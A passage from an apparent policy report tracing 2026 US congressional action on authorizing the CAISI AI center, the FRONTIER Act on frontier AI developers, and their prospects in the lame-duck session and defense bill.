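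The House Science Committee did make several additions, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. Bill Foster, who in 2024 had dismissed an institute without more money as "noise," won a requirement for standards on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Foushee added research on explaining how AI systems reach their results. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added a requirement that the center assess trends in AI systems that conduct AI research autonomously. All three amendments passed by voice vote. Foushee withdrew an amendment on assessing risks to children.

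In 2024, members of Congress had replaced "safety" with other words to win Republican votes. The 2026 committee still used the language of security, but it assigned the center some of the subjects that safety groups had raised in their November 2024 letter, including autonomous AI agents. It is not clear that the Senate would keep them.

The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act, 29 to 0, on the same day. That bill had failed in December 2024 along with the institute's bill, and the House committee has now approved the two together twice.

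### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan took the rules for developers out of their draft and introduced them as a third bill. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also replace state rules on those subjects with a single national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) does not mention CAISI.

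Splitting the package separated the center's authorization, which nobody on the Science Committee opposed, from the arguments over state laws. But authorization could also no longer benefit from any pressure on Congress to regulate the largest developers. The House referred the FRONTIER Act first to the Energy and Commerce Committee and then to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

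The bill's sponsors spent the late summer asking for a committee vote. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 24 that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the vote in September. On September 1, Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take up the bill (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). There is no public sign that the committee had voted on it by late November.

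### The 2026 lame-duck session

Two years after the October 2024 letter, supporters of a statute were again relying on the weeks after an election. The last reported formal step on any bill to authorize CAISI was the Science Committee's vote on June 25, 2026. As of late November, neither a full House vote on H.R. 9363 nor a Senate Commerce Committee vote on S. 3952 had been publicly reported.

The fiscal 2027 defense bill was again the most obvious place to authorize CAISI. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither version is publicly known to authorize CAISI. As in December 2024, its supporters may therefore need the negotiators to agree to add the authorization at the end.

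*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on November 2 that banks, utilities and other industries had also asked Congress to use the defense bill, in their case to extend the 2015 cybersecurity law until 2035. Their request had a deadline because a temporary measure kept the law's legal protections in force only until December 11, while CAISI, as in 2024, had no such deadline.

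AI measures had also nearly made it into the defense bill earlier in the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Negotiators were thus willing, at least for a time, to consider a civilian AI measure, but this is weak evidence that they would accept one on CAISI, which would still normally need Cruz's consent.

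The November midterm elections changed the incentives. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over the majority in January. This time Democrats might wait, since in 2027 they could seek more money for CAISI or the regulatory powers in the June draft. Republicans who prefer a small, voluntary center have a reason to settle the matter in December. But Trump will still be president next year, so Democrats cannot write the law alone.

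The effect on CAISI also depends on the chamber. In the House, the CAISI bill has unanimous support in committee under a Republican chairman, so a change of majority would affect its contents more than its chances. In the Senate, Cruz can remain chairman of the Commerce Committee only while Republicans hold the majority.

On November 25, 2026, Congress had three weeks left to work through a long agenda, and its first priority was funding the government, according to *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck* (Hagen, 2026). S. 3952, H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act will all lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.
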